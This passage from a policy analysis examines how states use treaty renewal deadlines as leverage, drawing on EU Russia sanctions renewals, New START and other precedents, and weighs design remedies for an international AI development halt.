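The sanctions on individuals came up for renewal in September, and this time France held out, along with Slovakia, to have Usmanov taken off the list. *EU sanctions rollover stalls over Russian oligarch Usmanov* (Zoria, 2026) reports that ambassadors ended a meeting without agreement when only one more remained before every listing expired. Usmanov's removal was part of an arrangement with Azerbaijan for a prisoner release, according to Euronews' *EU renews Russia sanctions but removes Usmanov at France's request* (2026). France was therefore practising linkage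 even though it did not want the sanctions to lapse.

Latvia strongly opposed taking Usmanov and another businessman, Mikhail Fridman, off the list. The EU removed both men and, in return, extended the other listings for 36 months, according to The Brussels Times' *EU members extend Russia sanctions but delist two oligarchs* (2026). Latvia and Estonia abstained, which under EU rules does not prevent a unanimous decision. The three Baltic states then put both men on their national lists, according to Großwald's *Council Renews the EU's Russia Individual Listings for 36 Months* (2026). These national listings partly replaced the EU ones.

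The longer term cut the number of renewal dates before late September 2029 from six to one. The EU gave up two names for three years, where Hungary had obtained three for six months, although in theory France could have demanded six times as much for the longer term. The comparison is rough, since the names mattered to different governments for different reasons. But it fits the idea that a state asks for whatever favour it needs at the time, and that fewer dates give it fewer chances to ask. Even so, Euronews' *'No one's happy'* (2026) reports that officials in Brussels fear a dangerous precedent.

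A fifteen-year AI halt would likewise expire once, instead of three times over the same period with five-year terms. But a long term gives less insurance, and governments know far less about what AI will be like in fifteen years than they did about a list of Russian businessmen.

Deciding on renewal early would take some pressure off each expiry date. In December 2019, fourteen months before New START was due to expire, Russia offered to extend it, and the Trump administration did not take up the offer. A state that expects its threat to grow stronger near the deadline has no reason to settle early, so the treaty itself would have to require an early decision. An AI halt could require a first vote two years before its expiry date and allow further votes if that one failed. A refusal would then start a negotiation while the halt stayed in force. It would also give everyone two years' notice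 that a race might be coming.

Short extensions can keep a measure in force while talks continue, but one that needs the holdout's consent is available only when the holdout also wants more time. In September 2026 the EU postponed the expiry of its sanctions listings by seven days, to 22 September, after its envoys failed to agree on a six-month renewal, according to The Straits Times' *EU envoys extend Russia sanctions by seven days to debate six-month renewal* (2026). That extension needed every member's consent. Russia refused a similar short extension over Syria in 2023.

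An automatic extension avoids this. Under Article 312 of the same EU treaty, if governments have not unanimously agreed on the next long-term budget when the old one ends, the last year's spending ceilings stay in force until they do. In late 2020, Hungary and Poland blocked the next budget over a rule that tied EU money to the rule of law. The existing ceilings would have carried over, but the extension did not cover a new pandemic recovery fund of 750 billion euros that the other governments wanted. Hungary and Poland dropped their veto after obtaining a declaration that delayed use of the rule. By then, the other governments had begun to discuss setting up the fund without them.

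In an AI halt, a single automatic extension of ninety days would only move the deadline. An extension that lasted as long as the talks would be nearly indefinite, and whichever government benefited most from the halt could prolong the talks. A middle course would be an extension of about a year, long enough to outlast an election or a crisis that one side was exploiting.

### Naming the states whose approval counts

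Finke suggests that a small group of named parties could decide for everyone if unanimity looks out of reach. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water has a similar rule for amendments, which need a majority of all parties, including the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union (now Russia). In January 1991 a conference of the parties considered extending the ban to underground tests. Most of those present favoured this, but the United States and Britain opposed it, and the treaty was not amended.

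Naming a group thus removes the veto of every state outside it and makes the vetoes inside it more valuable. For an AI halt made up of NATO's members and China, naming only the United States and China would remove 31 vetoes. In the earlier example with three parties, naming only the leader and the follower would prevent the third state from collecting its payment of 3, and the leader's leverage over the follower would return to its two-party level. Even without a vote, the Netherlands could still withhold its chip-making machines.

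### Which conditions the remedies attack

The four conditions for leverage were a lapse by default, a consent that the others need, unequal losses and no good substitute.

| Remedy | Precedent | Condition it attacks | Who gains leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority decision | EU freeze on Russian central bank assets, which also lost its end date | The need for one state's consent; here also the lapse by default | The Commission and large minorities |
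| Tacit renewal | Central Arctic fisheries agreement | The lapse by default, unless a party objects | Parties content to do nothing |
| No end date, with a three-quarters majority to lift | Whaling moratorium | The lapse by default and the need for one state's consent | Any bloc of more than a quarter of the votes |
| A trigger for one party | Resolution 2231 on Iran | The need for the consent of states that oppose sanctions | Whoever holds the trigger |
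| Longer terms | EU listings to 2029 | None; the state has fewer dates to use | Nobody in particular |
| Early decisions | Russia's 2019 offer on New START | None directly; the others have time to find a substitute | Nobody in particular |
| Automatic extensions | EU budget ceilings | The lapse by default, for a while | Parties content with the old terms |
| Approval by named parties | 1963 test-ban treaty | The need for consent from states outside the group | The named parties |

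None of these rules directly changes how much each side would lose from a lapse. For the United States and China, those losses matter more than the voting rule, because either country could wreck a halt whatever the vote. Drafters could change the losses by applying the withdrawal terms to expiry as well, so that a state that refused to renew would have to give up its large chip clusters, just as if it had withdrawn. In the earlier example, this would cut the payment the leader could demand from 2.5 to 0.5. The leader would have to accept that term when it signed, perhaps years before it knew whether it would want to renew.
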